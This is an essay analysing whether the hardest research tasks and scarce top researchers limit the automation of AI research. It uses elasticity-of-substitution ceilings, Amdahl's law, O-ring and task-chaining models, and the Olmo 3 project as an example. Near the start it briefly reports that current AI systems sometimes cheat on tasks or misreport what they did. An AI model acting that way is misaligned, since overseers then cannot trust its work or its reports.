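# Do the hardest tasks and the top researchers limit the automation of AI research?

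## What would it mean for the hardest tasks to limit AI research?

AI research, which companies often call AI R&D, is all the work of making AI systems better: ideas, code, experiments, data, training and evaluation. For most of the field's history, people did all of it. AI systems now do a large share, so each improvement to them can speed up the next. Researchers disagree about how far this feedback loop can go. One reason for doubt is that AI does some parts of the work much worse than others, and a project needs every part. If only a handful of exceptional people can do the remaining parts well, the pace of AI progress could depend on them as long as AI cannot match them.

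In September 2026 Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, published an overview of the debate, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* By then AI systems wrote most of the code inside the companies that build them. The best systems completed research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. According to Anthropic, the share of its research work that AI finishes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. But these systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they did, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and consider full automation in that time a serious possibility. They list four frictions that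 could slow the feedback loop of AI improving AI: tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. They concede that there is no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard or how much those tasks would slow things down.

### From a question to a trained model

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of a research project because its makers published nearly everything about how they built it. One question in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) was which data would make the model better at mathematics.

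The team first needed a cheap way to tell which datasets were better. Training a full-size model on every candidate dataset would have cost far too much, and small models do so badly at mathematics that their test scores can look like guessing. The team therefore built a separate set of tests for small models, scored by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and dropped tests whose results were too noisy to guide a decision.

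The team then considered 25 sources of data, some of which they made themselves. To make one, they took 7,500 problems from an existing training set and generated 100 similar problems for each, with worked solutions. Another promising dataset had licence restrictions, so they rebuilt it using a different model. They compared the sources in 80 short training runs. In a standard run, they gave a partly trained model 5 billion tokens (fragments of words) from the candidate source, mixed with 5 billion tokens of ordinary web text, and checked how its scores changed. They kept five sources. A source that works well alone can still do poorly when combined with others, so the team also ran five rounds of larger tests, putting the best material for mathematics, code and other skills into mixes of 100 billion tokens.

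The team then used the recipe to train the large model. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished system, including time lost to restarts after crashes. The training ran on a cluster of 1,024 processors that would have cost about $2.75 million to rent. The team spent the last nine days on post-training, which turns a text predictor into a system that reasons through problems and answers questions. There is little theory to guide post-training, so the team ran each stage several times with different settings. It also lost at least a day to instability.

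A task is one kind of work within research, and this project contains many: choosing the question, designing the measurement, making data, writing code, running experiments, deciding what the results mean, and maintaining the machines. The research group Epoch AI tried to list them all in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's database of occupations. The paper divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Economists who model automation usually simplify such a scale to yes or no, and write α for the automated share, the fraction of tasks that AI can perform.

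The time a task takes is a poor guide to how much it matters. Eight researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. They spent relatively little time forming hypotheses and a great deal coding and debugging, but both were crucial. AI has since taken over much of the coding and debugging. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that people at the company still had an advantage in "research taste", which means judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In the Olmo project, that would include deciding to trust small test runs as a guide to a model many times larger.

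### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

How much the remaining human tasks matter depends on how tasks combine. Two inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other. Two sources of mathematics problems are fairly good substitutes, so if the licence on one is a problem, researchers may be able to use the other. Inputs are complements when more of one raises the need for the other. Running experiments and interpreting them are complements, so a team that could run 800 experiments instead of 80 would gain little if its members could still interpret only 80.

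Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. At σ = 0, the scarcest task alone determines total output. Between 0 and 1, extra work on the plentiful tasks helps somewhat, but the scarce task still caps total output. Above 1 there is no cap, because enough of one task can make up for a lack of another. A bottleneck task's slow progress limits total output however fast the other tasks become, so bottlenecks in this strict sense require σ below 1.

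### The equation for producing ideas

Most formal work on the subject starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it reads:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes A to be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a model to a given standard. By one simple measure, the computation needed to train a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, so A rose 700-fold. R is the combined research output of everyone and everything working on the problem. The constant δ only sets the scale.

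The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling R raises the speed by only about 41%, because researchers working at the same time try the same things or have to wait for one another. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

The exponent β represents how ideas get harder to find as A grows. Dividing both sides by A gives its percentage growth rate, δ · R^λ · A^(−β). If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of research produces. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data collected on the web, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

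Together the exponents determine how fast research output must grow to keep A growing at a steady percentage rate. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1 (round numbers for illustration), research output must quadruple each time A doubles. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In this example, r is 0.5. Once AI itself supplies the research, it becomes important whether the true value of r is above or below 1.

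A and R are both hard to measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of chess programs, where the research input could be either the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one, so the estimate of r depends on which is used.

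A deeper problem is that R is a single number. The standard version adds up researchers weighted by their productivity, so enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead builds R from many tasks with σ below 1, so that extra workers on one task cannot fully make up for a shortage on another. Chan and colleagues raise a similar doubt about AI, noting that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

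### Takeoff and explosion

The equation describes a stronger feedback loop when AI contributes to R, because a higher A then raises R, which makes A rise even faster. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI progress accelerates once AI does much of AI research.

A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, with chips and human staff held fixed. In Tadepalli's formal version, the growth rate of A must keep rising as A rises, so a temporary spurt doesn't qualify, and neither does a company that doubles its pace of research and then stays at the new pace. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describe it more loosely as several years of progress compressed into one.

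Writers on this subject use the same terms to mean different things. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for what others call an explosion. According to a note by two researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, some people apply "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to fully autonomous progress. The distinctions matter here because a bottleneck could prevent an explosion but still allow a fast takeoff that later fizzles.

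### Three claims in one

The argument that the hardest tasks and the top researchers limit AI progress requires three claims to be true: research tasks are strong complements, only a few people are good at the tasks AI cannot do, and AI will not master those tasks soon. Any of these claims could be false while the others are true.

If complementarity is weak, brute force can substitute for judgement. The Olmo team did not need anyone who could name the five best sources of mathematics data in advance, because 80 test runs could identify them. In Anthropic's reply to the claim that human judgement is what counts, Favaro and Clark similarly argue that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But somebody still has to choose what to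 test, because large experiments cost too much to try everything.

Tasks that are hard for AI don't necessarily require scarce talent. As AI wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became a bottleneck. Reviewing code takes skill, but many competent engineers have it, and a company short of reviewers can hire more. The same would be true of restarting a crashed training run overnight, if AI could not be trusted to do it. The need for people to do such tasks can hold up research, but those people need not be top researchers. A shortage of people like Radford would be much harder to fix. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought suggests, in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, that there might be only "double digits" of top researchers behind the biggest innovations today, though this is an informed guess and not based on a count.

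Even if tasks are strong complements and talent is very scarce, the limit lasts only as long as AI stays bad at the hardest tasks. Favaro and Clark think taste may be another skill that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. They also allow that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Studies of how much eminent scientists matter to their fields cannot show which is right, because they measure differences among people.

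How long the hardest tasks limit AI research affects how much warning society gets. A rapid acceleration would bring forward the dangers of advanced AI and leave less time to prepare. Chan and colleagues stress that some defences cannot be hurried. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a vaccine also needs factories and clinics, while a virus spreads by itself. If a few hard tasks hold research back for many years, governments will have that time to watch and respond. If AI masters those tasks within a year or two, the period before the acceleration may look much the same from outside, and closer monitoring may not be enough to tell the two cases apart. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not settle the dispute between experts, because they start from different assumptions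 about how AI research works, and that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

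## How much can research speed up while people still do part of it?

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days, and AI becomes able to do 90 days' worth of that work instantly. The team still has to do the other 10 days of work, so it finishes projects ten times as fast. Making the AI better at the work it already does can't speed projects up any further. If the AI is instead only ten times as fast as people at its part, that part takes 9 days, the whole project takes 19, and the team finishes projects about 5.3 times as fast.

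Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits what extra processors can do. If a share p of the original time goes to work that becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). In the example, raising s from 10 to infinity less than doubles the speed-up. With infinitely fast AI, raising p from 90% to 99% increases the speed-up from 10 to 100.

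Amdahl's law describes work where every project needs the same amount of each task, which means the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0. Research is usually more flexible. If test runs like the Olmo team's became much cheaper, a team could run thousands and get by with a little less judgement. Any σ above 0 allows a bigger speed-up than Amdahl's law does.

### The ceiling on research capacity

In Tadepalli's version of the task model, a company has L human researchers and effective compute X, the research labour that AI supplies, measured in human-researcher equivalents. AI can do a share α of the tasks. People can do all of the tasks equally well.

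To get the most research done, the company spreads its AI labour evenly over the tasks AI can do and puts its people on the rest. Picture 100 tasks and 100 researchers, one per task. When AI takes over 90 of the tasks, the researchers who used to do them move to the remaining ten, and each of those now has ten people working on it. In general, if the whole set of tasks counts as 1, labour per task is X/α on the AI side and L/(1 − α) on the human side. Combining the two groups with elasticity σ gives the company's research capacity:

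R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With no automation, R equals L. So R is the number of human researchers who would get the same amount done without AI.

The formula holds as long as α is at most X/(L + X). Above that point, the AI labour is spread over so many tasks that each would get less work than a task done by people. Some people then go back to help with tasks that AI can do, and R is L + X. A company with 100 researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 100 reaches that point once AI can do half of the tasks.

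Now let AI labour become unlimited. Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and the term with X in it shrinks towards zero as X grows. Only the human term remains, and it simplifies to a ceiling:

R = L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of L.

| σ | α = 50% | α = 90% | α = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | about 6 | about 370 | about 134,000 |

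The row for σ = 0 repeats Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5, each number is the square of the one above it. In the 90% column of that row, one factor of ten comes from concentrating people on the remaining tasks, and the other comes from the unlimited supply of automated work, which partly makes up for the scarce human work. The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.61 nearly quadruples the ceiling at 90% and raises it thirteenfold at 99%.

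Each of these ceilings applies to a fixed α. When AI learns to do more tasks the ceiling rises, and most steeply near the end, so a company that goes from 90% to 99% gains far more room than one that goes from 50% to 90%. (Tadepalli's main question is whether α can rise fast enough, along with the supply of AI labour, to keep progress accelerating.)

The ceilings in the table also depend on researchers moving to the remaining tasks when AI takes over theirs. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones behind the equation for ideas), gave a simple example without such moves in a 2026 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development*. Half of the tasks in a cancer project become infinitely productive and the other half stay as they were. With σ at 0.5, total output is the harmonic average of one and infinity, which is two. The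 table gives four for the same case because the researchers whose tasks AI has taken over move to the other tasks and double the labour on them.

### When AI labour is scarce too

No company has unlimited AI labour. If σ = 0.5 and α = 90%, as before, and AI supplies 100 times as much labour as the human staff, capacity is L / (0.9²/100 + 0.1²), or about 55L, a little over half the ceiling. If AI supplies only ten times as much, capacity is about 11L.

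If AI can do 99% of the tasks and supplies 100 times as much labour as humans do, capacity is 101L, while the ceiling is 10,000L. The remaining human tasks hardly matter in that case, and the company needs more AI labour. Capacity can never exceed either L + X or the ceiling, so the enormous numbers in the right-hand column of the table are relevant only to a company with thousands of times more AI labour than human labour.

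Research speed grows less than capacity does, because some effort is duplicated. If λ in the equation for ideas is 0.5, a company with 55 times the capacity makes progress about 7.4 times as fast. Even this figure may be too high, because it assumes that doubling the research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion however large the effort already is. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this assumption is implausible for the huge increase in the number of "researchers" that automation would bring.

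### The marginal returns to intelligence

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar algebra to research of every kind, from drug design to software. The model starts from a fixed budget instead of a fixed staff. A laboratory spends its budget on human labour and machines, and gives a task to a machine only if the machine does it more cheaply. "Machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The speed of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones writes the strength of bottlenecks as θ = (σ−1)/σ, and most of the examples use θ = −1, or σ = 0.5.

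Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that people should talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. In the model, this return depends on the machines' share of research spending. If machines become 1% more productive, progress speeds up by 1% times that share. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. The remaining third includes buildings and materials that AI cannot replace, so a 1% improvement in machines speeds up progress by a third of a percent at best. The return also falls as machines improve, because the laboratory then spends a smaller share of its budget on them.

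Jones works through several cases of large improvements. The cases start with machines accounting for a third of the budget and, where the share of tasks they do matters, doing half of the tasks.

| What changes | Progress becomes faster by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do | 2.25 |
| The same, but only for AI, which does half of the machine tasks | 1.44 |
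| Machines take over all human tasks without becoming more productive | 2.25 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

In the third case, the fixed budget still limits the speedup even though no human bottleneck remains. The starting figures imply that machines do their tasks for a quarter of what people would cost, so giving them the rest of the work saves money but doesn't make that work free. Jones concludes that large speedups require both automating more tasks and making machines more productive. To make research ten times as fast, AI has to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however well it does them. If it takes over 60%, machines must also become about 100 times as productive. If it takes over 80%, they need to become only about ten times as productive.

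The 225-fold speedup has the same form as the ceiling in Tadepalli's model. People start with two thirds of the budget and keep a tenth of their tasks. Two thirds of a tenth is one fifteenth, and 15 squared is 225. Some of this gain comes from hiring, because once machine work costs nothing, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on people and employ 50% more of them. With a fixed staff, the same change would make research 150 times as fast, so the 225-fold speedup depends on more people of the right kind being available at the going wage.

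These results don't carry over directly to AI research. Jones expects superintelligent AI to speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all the tasks there are cognitive, and to do much less for particle physics or drug development, which depend on experiments. AI research has features of both, since its experiments run on computers but are expensive. One estimate that Tadepalli cites puts computing at about two thirds of research spending. Using two thirds instead of one third in the first case in the table would give a factor of 9. But "infinitely productive machines" would then have to include free experiments, and chips would still cost money even if AI became better at thinking.

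### What is known about σ

Tadepalli says that no estimate of σ exists for the tasks of AI research, so modellers have to assume a value. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff uses 0.67, and a 2024 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh uses 0.5. The value of 0.61 in the table of ceilings, which Tadepalli also adopts, comes from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the whole economy. GATE gives a range of 0.17 to 0.83. Over that range, the ceiling with 90% of tasks automated runs from 16 times the human staff to about 760,000 times. The lower ceiling would severely limit a company with a great deal of AI labour, but the upper one would not constrain it in practice.

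All these values draw on studies of how easily businesses in the wider economy substitute capital for labour. A factory's replacement of workers with machines is weak evidence of whether running more experiments can make up for poor judgement in choosing them.

Even as a guide to tasks in general, the capital and labour figures are probably too high. Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) explain in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that when machines become cheaper, a business uses more of them on the tasks machines already do and also moves some tasks from people to machines. The measured elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, while σ between tasks should include only the first, so the measured figure is an upper bound on σ. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with an average of 0.3 and newer work with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7, and they use 0.3 in their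 own model. With σ at 0.3, the ceiling at 90% automation is 27 times the human staff, compared with about 370 times at GATE's value.

In support, they point out that a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and computers are everywhere. Yet computers' share of all income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, businesses would have responded to its falling price by spending a larger share of their money on it. The decline is good evidence that σ was below 1 for computing in the economy as a whole. It does not give an exact value for σ, and the tasks of an AI company may combine differently from those of a retailer.

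*Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019) provides the closest thing to an estimate from research itself. It compares the citations that papers and patents received with the usual impact of the people on each team. If a strong colleague fully made up for a weak one, a team's impact would follow the ordinary average of its members. In all of the hundreds of fields studied, it fell below that average, toward the impact of the weaker members, and in the median field the best fit was roughly the harmonic average, or σ = 0.5. Benjamin Jones relies on this result for his choice of θ = −1. But the study compared teams with different members, not different amounts of work on each task, and team members often share tasks. It therefore shows that weak contributions drag down a joint result, but not whether abundant AI coding can make up for scarce human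 judgement.

Benjamin Jones also offers a test that needs no data, which is to check whether any important research task has already become vastly faster and whether progress then sped up dramatically. Statistical software does in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, and running such calculations is a large part of the job. Economics has not sped up to match. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. If σ were above 1, a nearly infinite gain on one such task should have had a dramatic effect, so the example is evidence against easy substitution. However, it can't show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.6, and those values have very different consequences. Jones also admits that nobody knows quite how to measure the rate of progress in economics.

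### Why nobody has measured it

To estimate σ, a researcher would need to see how total progress changes when the amount of work on one task changes and the work on other tasks stays the same. AI companies hold most of the relevant records. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each AI does, but, as Tadepalli points out, it published only the totals. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) says that companies could release many more useful facts and includes a list of requests.

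Full records would not settle it either. Managers move people to whatever is holding a project up, so the records would contain few cases in which one task stayed short of people while everything else went on as before. If a firm assigns more reviewers when its code is in bad shape, its records might even make it look as though reviewing slows research down. σ is also a simplification, because it gives every pair of tasks the same elasticity. For example, more test runs may replace some judgement about data, but they can't fix a crashed cluster. GATE acknowledges that real tasks could combine in much more complicated patterns, and that new tasks could appear as old ones are automated.

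Experiments would avoid the problem of managers' choices. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use company data to estimate a related elasticity, the one between computing power and research labour. Their estimates fell above or below 1 depending on how they counted computing, and they plan to run randomised trials. Benjamin Jones suggests using benchmarks to estimate σ between tasks. One benchmark, PaperBench, tests whether AI systems can replicate 20 machine-learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 parts that can be graded separately. An experimenter could give extra help on some parts, withhold it on others, and measure how much of the replication succeeds.

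Such an experiment would cost little relative to the importance of the answer, but its estimate would probably be too low. A team that suddenly had free coding would need months to work out how to do research differently, and a short trial would end before then. Replication also begins after someone has chosen the question and found a method that works, so the benchmark would not measure what matters most here, which is how far running many more experiments can substitute for knowing which ones to run.

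## What follows if one weak step can spoil the result?

The ceilings in the previous section depend on how much labour goes into each task, assuming that people do each task well. Research can also fail because someone does a single step badly. For example, if a team accidentally trains a model on the test questions, the test scores mean little, however good the rest of the work was.

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch. Of its thousands of components, one kind had malfunctioned in the cold that morning, the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the accident to illustrate a wider class of work, in which a mistake at any one of many steps can destroy most of the product's value. For example, clothes with slight flaws sell at half price, and a company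 with an excellent product can fail because of bad marketing.

### Multiplying qualities

In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks. A worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's step on average. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who works perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. If V is the value of a perfect product and mistakes at different steps are independent, then (leaving out capital, which Kremer includes)

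expected output = V · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

Because the qualities multiply, small differences in skill become large differences in output. Ten steps at a quality of 0.9 yield 35% of the maximum output, while ten at 0.99 yield 90%. If quality halves at two steps, output falls by 75%, even if every other step is done as well as before.

Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within one run of the process, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good chef. A company can run the whole process again with more mediocre staff, but each run is just as likely to go wrong. In the simple equation for ideas, by contrast, quantity can replace quality.

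The same multiplication explains why the best workers end up together. Suppose two companies each make a product in two steps, with one worker per step. Two of the available workers have quality 0.9 and two have quality 0.6. If each company hires one of each, both produce 0.54, for a total of 1.08. If the two best work together, the companies produce 0.81 and 0.36, for a total of 1.17. A company that already has a 0.9 worker gains 0.27 by replacing a 0.6 worker with a second 0.9 worker, but a company with two 0.6 workers gains only 0.18 by replacing one of them. The first company can therefore outbid the second for the remaining good worker.

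Now suppose AI improves nine steps of a ten-step project from 0.9 to 0.99 and people still do the tenth at 0.9.

| | Last step at 0.9 | Last step at 0.99 | Gain from improving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other nine steps at 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.384 | 0.035 |
| Other nine steps at 0.99 | 0.822 | 0.904 | 0.082 |

Improving the human step raises output by 10% in both rows, but the second row starts from a much larger output, so the improvement adds more than twice as much. More generally, the economist David Autor argued in a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

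The human step also limits the result, though only slightly in this example. If AI did its nine steps perfectly, output would be 0.9, the quality of the human step. If that quality were 0.2, output could never exceed 0.2. In the previous section's terms, multiplying qualities corresponds to σ = 1, the boundary below which abundance elsewhere can no longer make up for a scarce input. The human step is a bottleneck in the O-ring model because the quality of the other steps cannot exceed 100%. So the model gives a severe limit only where people do the remaining task badly, or where so few do it well that most projects have to manage without them.

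### More time for the remaining tasks

In Kremer's model, each worker has a fixed level of skill. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), quality depends on how much time a worker can give to a task, and each worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can take more care over strategy.

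The blog post *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the algebra. A worker with h hours and n tasks spends h/n on each and achieves quality a·h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. If machines take over k tasks at quality θ, the worker has h/(n − k) hours for each task that remains, and output becomes

θ^k · (a·h/(n − k))^(n−k)

If a worker does ten tasks and a machine takes over one of them at the worker's old quality, the worker has 11% more time for each of the other nine. Those nine improvements multiply, so output rises by a factor of 2.6. Output still rises with a worse machine, as long as it reaches 39% of the worker's old quality.

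In this model, companies tend to automate tasks in bundles. With the same machines, automating two tasks raises output to 6 times its original level, and automating three raises it to 12 times. Suppose renting a machine for one task costs three times what the worker used to produce. In units of that output, one machine adds 1.6 and costs 3, and two add 5 and cost 6, so both options lose money. Three add 11 and cost 9, so they make a profit. A manager who tried one task at a time would conclude that automation doesn't pay. A small improvement in the machines, or a small fall in their price, can therefore take a company from no automation to a great deal of it.

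Pay can rise during partial automation because the tasks the worker still does multiply a larger total. But the incentive to replace the worker rises too. The blog post gives the example of a $10 million investment that would automate one task. If the job has 19 other human tasks, the company still needs the worker, but if this is the last human task, the company saves the whole salary. Gans adds that once full automation becomes a credible threat, the effect on wages is harder to predict. In AI research, a scarce human skill becomes more valuable as AI improves at everything else, but so does a system that can supply that skill instead.

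These numbers probably overstate how much the focus mechanism matters in research, because quality in the model doubles whenever time doubles. Someone who checks a configuration file correctly 90% of the time can gain at most 11% from having all day to do it. Forming hypotheses leaves more room for improvement, but a researcher with ten times as long to choose an experiment is unlikely to choose ten times as well.

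### Chains of AI steps

Gans and Goldfarb let a company choose separately for each task whether a machine should do it. In practice an AI agent often completes several steps before anyone looks at the result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model this as a chain. AI does a run of consecutive steps, a person checks only the final output, and if it is wrong the AI starts the chain again. The probabilities of success multiply, as in Kremer's model, so a chain succeeds less often than any one of its steps. What the company saves is checking, because every return to a person takes up human time. The expected human time for a chain is

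time for one check / (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₘ)

where each q is now the AI's chance of getting that step right.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. A person needs 25 units of time for the first, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Checking the final output takes 4 units, while checking the first step on its own would take as long as doing it. If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and AI the third, which takes 35.4 units of the person's time. But if AI does all three in a chain, it succeeds about one time in four, and the person spends 15.6 units checking the attempts. AI should therefore do the second step even though it fails at it 70% of the time, because stopping for a person to do it would take more of their time than trying the chain again.

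This weakens the assumption that the tasks AI does worst will stay with people. It also means that α, the share of tasks AI can do, leaves out the order of the tasks, which matters. In another of their examples, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. If the steps alternate, the plan that needs the least human time uses no AI and takes 28 units. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24. As AI becomes more reliable, the gains arrive unevenly. Better models make only a modest difference until one is good enough to handle a longer chain of steps and the company reorganises the work.

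Passing work between people also takes time. Whoever takes over needs to know what the last person did and why, so a company may leave a simple chore with a highly paid employee. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board because finding and instructing someone else mid-lecture would take longer. A top researcher who has spent weeks on an experiment may keep its small tasks for the same reason, even if AI could do them.

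To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which tasks AI can do with records of how people use Anthropic's models. AI did consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those next to other steps it did, and it did a smaller share of the work where the steps that suited it were scattered. The records don't give the order of the tasks in an occupation, so the team used a language model to supply it. They then found the same patterns in business processes that practitioners had documented in order. These results are reasonable support for chaining in ordinary office work.

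Two of the model's assumptions fit AI research less well. First, the model counts only human time, so a failed attempt adds only the time someone spends checking it. That is reasonable for a script that an agent can rewrite twenty times, but a team cannot restart a two-month training run twenty times. Second, the model assumes that the person at the end of the chain notices the failure. A program that crashes is easy to reject, but an experiment that runs to the end with the wrong baseline may produce a result that looks normal. A reviewer who sees only the final chart has little chance of catching the mistake.

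### When only the best attempt counts

Unlike a space shuttle, much of science seems to depend more on its best parts than on its worst. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who writes the newsletter Experimental History, distinguishes weak-link problems, where the worst parts determine overall quality, from strong-link problems, where the best parts do. Food safety is a weak-link problem, while music is a strong-link problem because people listen to what they like and can easily ignore bad songs. Mastroianni argues that science is a strong-link problem too. Chemists once thought that a substance called phlogiston escaped from burning things, but they dropped the idea and it does no harm now. By this reasoning, peer review and cautious grant committees are a mistake, since they screen out unusual good work along with the bad.

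Some readers of Experimental History disagreed. One wrote that many people use ordinary research in their jobs and need the average study to be sound. Another pointed to Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism, a single bad study that did enormous damage. Experimental History replied that understanding the world is a strong-link problem, while getting everyone to believe the right things is a weak-link one. The two problems are hard to separate inside an AI company, where colleagues may build on a result the week it appears.

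Both forces can operate in the same system. In the growth model from Charles Jones's *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, inputs depend on one another, so a problem at any point in a production chain reduces output. But consumers switch easily between finished goods, so the most productive industries have a disproportionate effect on the total. AI research plausibly has a similar structure. Most steps within a project have to work, but a company can adopt the best result from many projects and discard the others.

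In a pure search, success depends on the number of tries as well as their quality. If each idea has a 1% chance of working, a hundred independent ideas give a 63% chance that at least one works, and three hundred give 95%. When ideas vary in quality, the relevant measure is the expected quality of the best one. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten ideas will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.5, and the best of a thousand 3.2, so each tenfold increase in the number of ideas adds less than the one before.

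A better source of ideas therefore needs far fewer tries to get an equally good result. A researcher whose average idea is one standard deviation better can expect the best of ten ideas to be as good as the best of a typical researcher's hundred. To match a thousand ideas from the better researcher, the typical one would need roughly 50,000. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. If a few ideas are far more valuable than the rest, extra tries help much more. Under one common distribution of this kind (a Pareto distribution with exponent 2), a hundred times as many tries makes the best idea about ten times as valuable. Whether large numbers of AI researchers could make up for a lack of brilliant ones therefore depends a great deal on how the value of ideas in AI research is distributed.

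All this assumes that the team can tell which idea is best. Usually it has only an imperfect signal, such as a small experiment or an expert's opinion. Let ρ be the correlation between that signal and an idea's true quality, so 0 is a blind guess and 1 is perfect judgement. If both follow bell curves and the team picks the idea with the highest score, the expected quality of its choice is ρ times the expected maximum.

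| Ideas considered | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

A perfect judge with ten ideas does better than a poor judge with ten thousand. The ability to recognise a good idea multiplies the value of the whole search, just as the quality of an O-ring step multiplies the value of a product. So even in strong-link research, poor judgment about which ideas to keep can spoil the result.

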